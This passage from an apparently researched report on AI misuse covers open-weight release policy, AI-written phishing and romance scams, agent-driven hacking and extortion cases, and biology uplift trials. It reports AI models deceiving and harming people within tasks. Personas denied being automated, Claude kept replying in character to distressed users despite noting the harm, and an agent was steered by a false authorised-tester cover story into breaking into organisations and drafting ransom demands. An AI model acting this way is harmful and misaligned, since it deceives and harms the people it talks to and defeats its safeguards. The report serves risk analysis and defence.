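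Most of these benefits don't require a model without refusals. The clinic has no use for one that helps with fraud. But with present methods, a government can't permit open weights and also prevent stripped copies, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. A safeguard that withstood alteration would make it possible to do both, which is why research on tamper resistance matters so much to this dispute. Such a safeguard still wouldn't satisfy those who object to companies setting the limits at all.

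Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that developers should have to show that a powerful model is safe before they publish its weights. Until then, developers could give access to approved researchers or users. Their main argument is that a developer can publish a withheld model later but can't take back one it has already published. They also point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent after hardly any tests.

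That last point can also be used to argue against limits. If a similar model is already available, holding one back protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. Limits would work only if most leading developers followed them, including those in China, where developers released the strongest open-weight models that AISI tested. Even then, honest users would go without a model while it was held back.

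In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence about the much weaker models of that time, but little evidence about models that can carry out long attacks on computer networks. The public has had such models for only a few months.

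Supporters and opponents of limits on open-weight models are often talking about different harms. Models good enough to write false news and fraudulent letters are already on millions of computers, so holding back a new release would change almost nothing. For abilities that no open-weight model has yet, such as the hacking skills of the strongest hosted models, a delay could still give defenders time to repair the most important systems. The case for limits is therefore strongest for the few most capable models, and it depends on whether defenders use the delay to make those repairs.

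## Scams: holding many convincing conversations at once

Models that anyone can download already write a good begging letter, but a letter is only the start of most scams. To get a stranger's savings, a scammer has to write fluently in the victim's language and keep the conversation going for weeks. If the victim asks for a call, the scammer also needs a believable voice or face. Finally, the money has to reach the scammer by a route that banks and police can't easily block.

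AI lowers these barriers unevenly. It has almost removed the language barrier, and it can do much of the typing that long conversations require. It helps somewhat with faking voices and faces, but very little with receiving the money.

### Emails written for one person

Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from someone trustworthy, to get the recipient to open a link or hand over a password. Most phishing emails are generic. Spear phishing uses an email written for one person, which works better but takes research.

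In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI could research the targets of phishing emails. They recruited 101 people around universities, who expected marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. One group got an ordinary phishing email and another got one written by human experts. For the other two, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email to match, with a human check for only one of the groups. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

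Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial as part of a German university's phishing training. They started with only the staff's email addresses and ran open-weight models on their own machines. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked the link.

| Kind of email | 2024 trial (101 people) | 2026 trial (7,741 people) |
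|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% | 10% |
| The same, with a human check | 56% | Not tested |
| Written by a human expert | 54% | 24% |

The two trials aren't directly comparable. The 2024 participants had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, so the tool started with some information about them. The staff in 2026 had received a warning about phishing a week before the first emails arrived. The 2024 groups also had only about 25 people each, so one more click would have raised a group's rate by about four percentage points.

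The human experts worked differently too. In 2024 they wrote a single invitation to join a research project and sent it to everyone in their group. In 2026 a researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 recipients and got more than twice the AI's click rate. But the AI system sent 3,310 personalised emails at about 3 cents each and got 330 clicks, which would have taken a person about 160 hours at the researcher's pace and success rate.

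Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but that probably overstates its effect. They could personalise emails only for people with information online, while most recipients of the generic emails had none. About 600 people who did have such information got a generic email, and roughly 5% to 7% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2. More information didn't help the AI, since the people with the longest profiles clicked least. The university also let all the emails through its spam filter, so the trial measured only how people responded to emails that reached them.

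In 2024, Heiding and colleagues also estimated what such emails would earn. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a mid-range rate taken from ordinary marketing. On these figures, an AI email and an expert's email each bring in about $1.70, but they estimated that the expert's takes half an hour and the AI's takes one minute. After subtracting the average Russian wage that a scammer could otherwise earn, the expert's method loses $2 an hour and the AI's makes about $95. They concluded that AI could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

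That estimate depends on generous assumptions. It allows half an hour per email, but in one trial a single expert email served 25 people, although the researchers doubted that it would work on a more varied audience. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and acknowledged that this probably made their profit estimates too high. Building the tool took them about 260 hours, worth about $16,000, and at the middle payment rate an operator would have to target about 10,000 people to recover the cost. A coding agent could now do much of that work, so an operator would probably need fewer targets today.

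*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a later trial in which 108 older volunteers in California received 268 AI-written emails. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The trial shows that AI-written phishing can fool older people, but it doesn't measure uplift because nobody received a human-written email for comparison. One of the people who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment.

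### Weeks of friendly conversation

Romance-baiting is a scam in which a stranger befriends or courts the victim online and, after weeks or months, recommends a fake investment. Criminal gangs run many of these scams from guarded compounds in South-East Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or for these compounds, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff spent their time finding victims and winning their trust. Senior staff took over to ask for money.

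All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards described daily use of ChatGPT, which workers used to polish and translate their messages and draft replies. But Gressel and colleagues heard of no gang that had handed the weeks of trust-building entirely to AI. The insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. AI may be worth more to a lone scammer than to a gang, because a lone scammer would otherwise have to do all the typing.

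Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could win a stranger's trust by asking 22 people to chat on WhatsApp for a week with two new acquaintances. One was a university employee and the other an AI agent, but the participants believed that both were human. On the last day, each acquaintance asked them to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) installed it when the AI asked, and four (18%) did when the human asked.

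Participants also said they trusted the AI more, and sent it most of their messages. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the participant accepted the excuse. After the researchers revealed that one of the two had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it.

A real scammer would probably have done better than the university employees, who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs. Workers in the compounds have months of practice, and their bosses threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas. The human and the AI also recommended different apps, which may have affected the result. Participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show whether an AI could keep a stranger talking through the first few days, when many targets lose interest. Installing a free app is a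 far smaller step than handing over savings.

Refusals do little to prevent this kind of scam, because almost every message in it is friendly and harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three companies' content filters. The filters flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason, such as labeling a joke as harassment. The commercial models they tested also claimed to be human whenever instructed to.

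### A voice on the phone

A cautious victim may ask to speak to the other person. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the compounds routinely met such requests with short video calls, using software to replace the worker's face with another. For phone calls, scammers can use voice cloning, in which software learns to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings.

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* describes two listening studies in which people were bad at detecting cloned voices. In one, participants heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some of the voices were clones. In the other, they heard one voice at a time and judged how natural it was. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked whether cloned voices seem more human than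 real ones, as some AI-generated faces do. The clones sounded realistic but did not yet seem more human than real voices.

The listeners in these studies judged recordings, not live calls. On a live call, a mother can ask her supposed son something only he would know, and a scammer with a perfect copy of his voice may have no answer. But she may also be frightened and in a hurry, especially if the caller claims to have had an accident. The listeners were under no such pressure, so their results can't show how often a cloned voice would get someone to pay.

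### The dating apps with 4,700 invented people

The clearest case of AI holding thousands of conversations at once involved a company. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using its Claude models to run more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio advertised the service as fully human.

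That is up to 94 messages per user, or about seven a day. If people had written them at one message a minute, the studio would have needed about 350 workers on eight-hour shifts, every day of the week.

About three in four of the profiles users swiped through were AI personas. Matching and chatting used up an allowance, which users could refill by buying coins in the app. The studio instructed the personas never to admit being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and visitors and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot. Some users confided that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm to the user in its reasoning but still replied in character.

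The rest of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They could appear live on camera and follow a user back from a genuine account, which the personas couldn't do. These workers used AI too, tapping one of three replies suggested by a small model from another company.

The studio already used different models for conversation, suggested replies and pictures. It would presumably have automated the video calls too if it had found a cheap and convincing way. In this operation, a live call was therefore still a good way to tell a person from a bot. But the calls with paid workers were also part of the deception, because a user who had seen one real face on the app had more reason to trust the other profiles, most of which were fake.

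A person working alone could not easily copy this. AI let the studio hold many more conversations, but the studio supplied nearly everything else, including developers, a paid workforce, apps that had passed the stores' reviews and a system for taking payments. Anthropic did not publish how much users lost. Each may have lost only a small amount, since they were paying for messages rather than handing over their savings.

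### A bot that served other scammers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a service better suited to individuals. Its makers marketed it for romance scams, and it ran as a bot on the messaging app Telegram with more than 10,000 users a month. Users could choose from several AI models, including Claude, which the makers advertised as a "high EQ model" (one with high emotional intelligence). The bot could write compliments and replies to victims in other languages and improve profile pictures. It supported scams against people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

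The dating-app studio ran whole conversations automatically, whereas the bot seems mainly to have helped people write their own messages. It made its users more fluent and charming but saved them less work than the studio did, because they still had to find victims, send the messages and remember to write again the next day.

Anthropic presents the bot as a sign that AI can greatly lower the barriers to this kind of fraud. It is probably the best evidence in these cases that newcomers may be benefiting, because a ready-made service requires little skill. But the 10,000 monthly users can't all be counted as new scammers, since some may have been curious and others may have worked for gangs that were running scams long before the bot existed.

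### Receiving the money

In the compounds, the most experienced people handle the last stage of a romance-baiting scam. They let the victim withdraw a small profit to build confidence, then press for larger investments and invent fees when the victim asks for the money back. They also run the fake trading platform and launder the proceeds. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that this work was too important to leave to AI, since one mistake could waste weeks of preparation.

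Herley's point that thieves need go-betweens to move money out of reach applies differently here, because the victim willingly sends cryptocurrency and no bank can reverse the transfer. But the gang still has to turn it into ordinary money without being traced by the police. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion through scam-linked accounts in four years, and that fewer than one in 2,000 perpetrators are caught. Established gangs have evidently found ways to do this, but a newcomer with a chatbot has none of their contacts.

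The dating-app studio avoided much of this difficulty by selling its deception as an ordinary in-app purchase. Someone who asks a victim for gift cards or a direct bank transfer may not need a laundering network, at least for small sums. The difficulty of receiving the money is therefore a strong barrier to large frauds, but less so to small ones.

### What the loss figures can't show

Heiding and Lermen cite FBI data showing that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 each on average. They also cite data from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, showing that older people's reports of costly impersonation scams more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024.

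We can't tell from these figures how much of the loss AI caused. Victims seldom know whether a person or a machine wrote the messages. Many are too ashamed to report the fraud, and a campaign that encourages them to come forward can raise the figures even if fraud hasn't increased. Fraud was also growing for other reasons. Phishing complaints to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, and ChatGPT existed for only the last 13 months of that period.

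The figures also don't measure the number of offenders. If losses double, there may be twice as many scammers, or the same gangs may be reaching twice as many people with better translations. Losses could rise while the number of offenders falls, if gangs replace their typists with software.

Most of the known cases involve groups that were probably running scams already. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers networks that appeared to operate from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mostly fitted ChatGPT into their existing methods, using it to translate, write messages and fill social media accounts. One group invited people to a chat in which half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their profits. The scammers had written every part and translated the conversation from Chinese in one go. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office work, such as assigning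 desks and beds. OpenAI found lone scammers as well, but published cases can't show what share of offenders work alone.

### Asking a chatbot whether it is a scam

People also use chatbots to identify and avoid scams. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that people were using ChatGPT for this millions of times a month, and estimated that this was up to three times as often as people used it to carry out scams. The estimate compares numbers of uses, which may differ greatly in their effects. A scammer can send one translated script to thousands of people, while someone who checks a suspicious message usually protects only themselves. OpenAI also didn't explain how it made the estimate, which must depend on how many scammers it can recognise.

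Chatbots can be good at detecting phishing emails. In the journal version of the 2024 phishing trial, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The model caught all nine phishing emails written by human experts but missed about a fifth of the ordinary ones from online collections. Newer models may well do better.

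However, scammers can use the same models, and Heiding and Lermen warn that scammers can rewrite a message until the model no longer flags it as suspicious. They add that a fraudulent message can be word for word the same as an honest one, in which case the fraud can't be detected from the text alone.

A chatbot also can't help people who never think to ask it. In the WhatsApp experiment, one participant began to wonder whether a new friend was using AI to write replies, and asked the friend. The friend claimed to be typing between work projects, and the participant believed it.

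## Hacking and extortion by people without a team

Unlike a scammer, who needs the victim to cooperate, a hacker may not have to talk to anyone until the ransom demand. But breaking into a company's computers and finding something worth stealing takes technical skill and a lot of tedious work, which criminal groups often split among specialists. AI agents can now do much of this work, so one person can attack many organisations at once. It is rarely clear from the published cases how much that person already knew about hacking.

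### From advice to action

Security analysts divide an intrusion into stages. The attacker first looks for targets and possible ways in (reconnaissance), then breaks in (initial access). Next, the attacker gains wider powers over a system (privilege escalation) and moves from the first computer to others on the same network (lateral movement). The attacker then collects valuable data and copies it out (exfiltration). An extortionist finishes by demanding payment.

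A chatbot can advise on any of these stages, but the user has to carry out the advice, notice when it is wrong, report what happened and ask what to do next. An agent can run commands itself, read the output and try something else when a command fails, so it can get past many of the errors that would leave a beginner stuck.

The agent also saves labour. Suppose that breaking into a company and copying its records takes 200 small steps, and that someone following a chatbot's advice spends five minutes on each. One company would take nearly 17 hours, and ten would take about a month of full-time work. If an agent handles the steps, the person might spend half an hour per company choosing the target and checking the results, or five hours for all ten. The agent can also work on all ten at once and overnight.

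These numbers are invented, but some real operations divide the work similarly. In one case Anthropic described in 2026, a criminal group stole login tokens, which keep a user signed in, from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

Schneier (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that AI is rapidly changing the gap between skill (roughly, what people know) and ability (what they can get done). A reader of his website disagreed, saying the real problem was scale. Agents could affect both, but there is much better evidence that they have changed the scale at which one person can work.

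### Seventeen organisations in a month

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort its owners. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen records instead of locking the victims' files until they paid, as many extortionists do with ransomware.

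The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions that the agent used in every session. It listed preferred methods and the kinds of targets to prioritise, and it included a cover story that the user was an authorised security tester. The agent scanned thousands of possible entry points, and the campaign targeted organisations that looked vulnerable. During the break-ins, the agent searched networks, collected passwords and wrote malicious software. According to Anthropic, the instructions were only a guide, and the agent still made decisions about how to get into a network and which data to take.

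The agent also did work that calls for some business sense. It analysed the victims' stolen financial records to decide how much to demand and wrote a separate ransom note for each organisation. It drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the people named in the data. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, occasionally more, with deadlines of two or three days. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

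It doesn't describe the criminal's background either. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person could now do what might have taken a team. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes him as beginning with "If you're a sophisticated actor", so he seems to have had a skilled attacker in mind. The standing instructions contained detailed methods, which also suggests experience, though the criminal could have copied them. The case is good evidence that an agent can replace a team, but not that it can replace expertise.

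### The activist with 42 targets

The French-speaking activist mentioned earlier used stolen access keys to run a hacking campaign in the spring of 2026. The 42 targets were European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and the activist broke into at least 14 of them.

The activist chose a political movement to attack and directed the work. A program divided tasks among several agents, which did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The activist also used Claude to turn a previously undocumented flaw into an attack that worked on at least four websites.

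The activist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions. Anthropic estimates that the activist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases in all. The databases included details of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and applications from students, some of them children. At one media outlet, the activist gathered information about thousands of readers' browsers while looking for a way into the editors' accounts.

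The activist then combined this material with tens of millions of records from other breaches, including health identifiers and justice system data. They used it to build a search engine on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who runs a site. Visitors could look up people linked to the targeted movement by name. Anthropic found that one person had built the whole platform. Much of the work was ordinary software engineering, which coding agents do well.

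Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into serious threats, but gives no evidence of what this activist could do before using AI. The activist's private laboratory and team of agents suggest experience, but Claude helped create the laboratory, and a good programmer who had never hacked anything might be able to manage the agents.

### People who seemed to depend on AI

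A British ransomware seller in Anthropic's 2025 report looks more like a novice. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025 and sold packages for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic inferred from the seller's requests that this person couldn't write the encryption or fix faults without Claude. That inference is uncertain, because people also ask for help with things they could do themselves. Anthropic describes the product as capable, but reports no attack in which a buyer used it.

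The same report describes North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote technical jobs and earn money for their government. They seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. Such workers used to need years of training at elite universities. This is better evidence that AI can make up for missing skills, because their work had to satisfy real employers. But they were doing ordinary programming, not breaking into a defended network, and a state programme supported them.

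Another user, a Russian-speaking developer, already knew a lot about how Windows works internally and used Claude mainly to write the code. Samples of the malicious software appeared on a public scanning site within two hours of Claude generating it. Claude apparently saved this developer time, whereas it seems to have enabled the British seller to make software they couldn't have made without it.

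### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Case studies usually cover the most striking operations, but *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

| What people used AI for | Share of accounts |
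|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67% |
| Making files or code harder to detect | 65% |
| Gathering data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Weakening security software | 55% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare an attack or to handle data. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it for lateral movement, which is difficult because the attacker has to adapt to an unfamiliar network while its defenders may be watching.

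In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected that AI would not help less-skilled attackers with lateral movement over the next two years. Guru and colleagues' results suggest that this had begun to change by March 2026. They report that more low- and mid-skilled people were using AI in live operations in the second half of the study, but they don't give a number.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the AI's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second six months.

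Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28 (0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other parts of the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total before making this comparison so that they weren't partly comparing skill with itself.

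The number of methods a person used was an equally poor guide to risk. A spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, though it used about as many methods as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators set up an agent to link the stages and make decisions along the way.

### Why the scores need caution

The 832 accounts include only those that Anthropic detected and banned and that had enough detail for the researchers to classify, so they aren't a random sample. Someone who made one or two vague requests would probably be excluded, and someone who used an open-weight model would never appear. The study also counts each account as one attacker, although one person can hold many accounts.

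This kind of selection can hide a link between skill and risk. If investigators noticed an account only when its user was clearly skilled or its activity was clearly dangerous, the data would leave out unskilled people doing nothing very dangerous. It would still include skilled people doing fairly harmless things and unskilled people doing dangerous ones, so skill would seem to matter less than it does. Errors in judging skill would also weaken the correlation, and these are likely when AI has written much of the code.

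The score measures concern rather than harm, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean more victims. A traditional risk formula multiplies its factors, so an attack with no chance of success scores zero. Guru and colleagues add the factors instead, to catch worrying activity even when one is missing or unknown. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a dangerous program with an agent. This still counts as a risk, although nobody intended an attack.

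Some of the findings may also follow from the scoring rules. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, but they may have scored higher partly because lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. They also conclude that more people are using AI for hacking. That may well be true, but a rising share of risky accounts in a selected group can't establish it. Anthropic chose the accounts, designed the score and applied it to its own data. Another company with different users and detection methods might have found a different trend.

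### What Google and the British agency expect

Google's threat intelligence team published its own assessment in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, apparently motivated by money, whose agents collected thousands of login details in under six hours. The agents scanned for the details and handled technical problems without an operator. But the attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems before using the agents, so this case doesn't show that an agent could have carried out the initial break-in.

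Google had not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. But Klein said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the 2025 extortion campaign. The two companies may mean different things, since an agent can take part in every stage of an attack while a person still sets the goals and steps in at important moments.

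Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, summarises the same assessment. His headline is about resources, which are easy to confuse with skill, but an expert hacker can have no staff and little money. Like Anthropic's cases, Google's assessment shows more clearly that attackers no longer need a team than that they no longer need training.

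The NCSC thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. A single attack by an established gang would fulfil the forecast, so it isn't a prediction about beginners. States are also a larger concern. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames them for 75% of cyberattacks on British infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

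The NCSC's forecasts for 2028 also include attackers using AI on a large scale against known weaknesses in old technology, according to RUSI, a British defence research institute. Attackers don't have to discover these weaknesses themselves. They have to find the many organisations that haven't fixed them, and AI agents can do that for someone working alone.

On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping people find many more software flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both reports can be true, because established attackers may have switched to AI without launching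 more attacks in total. The NCSC hasn't said how many of the people behind the new attacks are beginners.

The NCSC also said that the attackers' AI tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. This is more reassuring about professional criminals, who could already do these things and now do them faster, than about novices, who may not know methods that every professional knows.

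### What a beginner would still have to do

To measure how much agents help novices, researchers would have to give the same hacking tasks to novices with AI, novices without it, and the AI alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. If an agent can complete a task by itself, a novice may only need to start the agent and give it a goal.

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models working alone have solved the hardest hacking test that the British government's AI Security Institute has built. Nobody had planted a flaw in the test for the models to find. On 1 December 2026, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

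A model that passes such a test won't turn every user into a hacker, partly because access to the strongest models is an obstacle. In the hacking cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, the attackers had used weaker Claude models, and the company found no malicious activity on its most capable ones, which have extra safeguards against such use. The cases may therefore understate what people could do with the best models, but they also show that criminals can't necessarily use a strong model just because it exists.

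Someone also has to connect the model to the software that carries out its commands. The 2025 extortionist and the French-speaking activist both did some of this work themselves. It is getting easier because anyone can download attack software like that used in several of the operations in Anthropic's 2026 report. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of such software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. A beginner may still struggle to get the software running or to recognise when an agent has wrongly reported success.

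Agents don't remove the danger of getting caught either. One criminal in the 2026 report ran an elaborate operation that searched 1.8 million mobile apps for login details, but left the address of one of their servers exposed, along with the access codes for several of their bots. Mistakes like these help investigators, and a novice seems likely to make more of them. An agent that attacks dozens of organisations also leaves traces at each one.

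### Old weaknesses and uncertain payments

Most successful attacks in the NCSC's review used familiar methods, such as stolen login details and known flaws in systems connected to the internet. For large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, Constantin reports. The review covers the year to August 2026, before AI-assisted attacks rose markedly, but the agency found that the weaknesses behind those later attacks were not new either. Horne told organisations that the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers could now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale.

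Anthropic similarly concludes that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The activist did use an undocumented flaw, but it was a new example of a familiar kind. The lack of new techniques limits what AI has added so far, but it does little to limit the harm to victims, such as a hospital that loses its patient records.

People were still heavily involved in choosing targets and making money in the operations that Anthropic studied. In the 2025 campaign, however, scans largely determined which organisations the criminal attacked, and the agent advised on how to profit from them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what attackers aim to do, even as it makes them faster and more efficient.

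An AI agent can easily write a hundred ransom notes, but it can't ensure that anyone pays. A Russian-speaking criminal described in the 2026 report took about 26 gigabytes of data from one company and hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million by ransoming or selling it. Anthropic doesn't report a payment. Another attacker claimed to have received $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies through legitimate programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, while also extorting those companies.

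The activist didn't need anyone to pay, because once the stolen records were searchable by name, anyone who wanted to harass a party member or donor could look that person up. Closing the activist's accounts could not remove copies that others had already made.

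## Violence and weapons: where knowledge is not the only barrier

A hacker can carry out a whole attack from a computer. When a command fails, the computer usually returns an error message, and an AI agent can read it and try again within seconds. Someone trying to build a weapon learns much less from failure. One attempt may take days and use up materials that are hard to replace, and the result may not show what went wrong.

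Several barriers to physical attacks therefore remain even when the information is easy to get. The attacker needs materials, which some suppliers sell only to customers they have checked. Making a weapon may also take hands-on skill, much of it tacit knowledge that people pick up by watching and practising. A cookbook can tell a beginner to knead dough until it feels right, but the beginner won't know what that feels like without having made bread. The work takes time and space too, and every purchase or failed test gives a shopkeeper, neighbour or relative a chance to notice.

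Many violent attacks need almost no technical skill. A person with a knife or a legally bought gun already has the means to kill, so if they haven't acted, it is probably because of doubt, fear or the lack of a plan. The main uncertainty for simple attacks is therefore whether a chatbot can strengthen someone's resolve, while for complex weapons it is whether AI can make up for missing skill.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

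*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest published test of AI's help with hands-on biology. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Between June and August 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that stood in for parts of the work of making a virus. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests about biology.

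Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help more with the individual steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked.

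When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. The researchers had designed the trial expecting about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few finished, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

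Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy sample looks like. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and a novice may not recognise bad advice. Heavy users of the models did no better at keeping cells alive than light users. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to trust the models somewhat less, while people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

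METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and helped run the trial, reports that the result surprised most specialists and forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk. METR also warns that such trials may underestimate how much AI can help people with more practice using it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped a model identify what was going wrong.

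### Biology problems on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much more uplift when the work was done entirely on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months. Another 47 had scientific training and programming experience, and most of them did one long computing task. Nobody in either group had much experience of complex biological experiments. The models were again from mid-2025.

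| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based trial |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Five hands-on tasks over eight weeks | Eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Without AI | 6.6% finished the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| With AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |

AI increased novices' accuracy by a factor of about three and a half, which is a large gain. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which compare right answers with wrong ones.

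Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that experts tried. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become experts. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that many novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers.

AI made no clear difference on one problem set, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper they needed. Zhang and colleagues suggest this removed the work of finding the right literature, which AI would otherwise have helped with. That explanation is uncertain because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests.

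### Why the trials point different ways

The results of the two trials are compatible. In the computer trial, a model could supply a correct answer that completed the task, whereas laboratory participants still had to carry out the answer by hand and notice mistakes. The main laboratory result also counted only people who finished three difficult tasks, so it missed most of the partial progress that AI seemed to produce. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

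Both trials left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. The laboratory participants had a fully equipped workplace and materials, had no reason to hide their work, and did each task separately. A lone novice would have to get the equipment and materials and combine the tasks into one project without raising suspicion.

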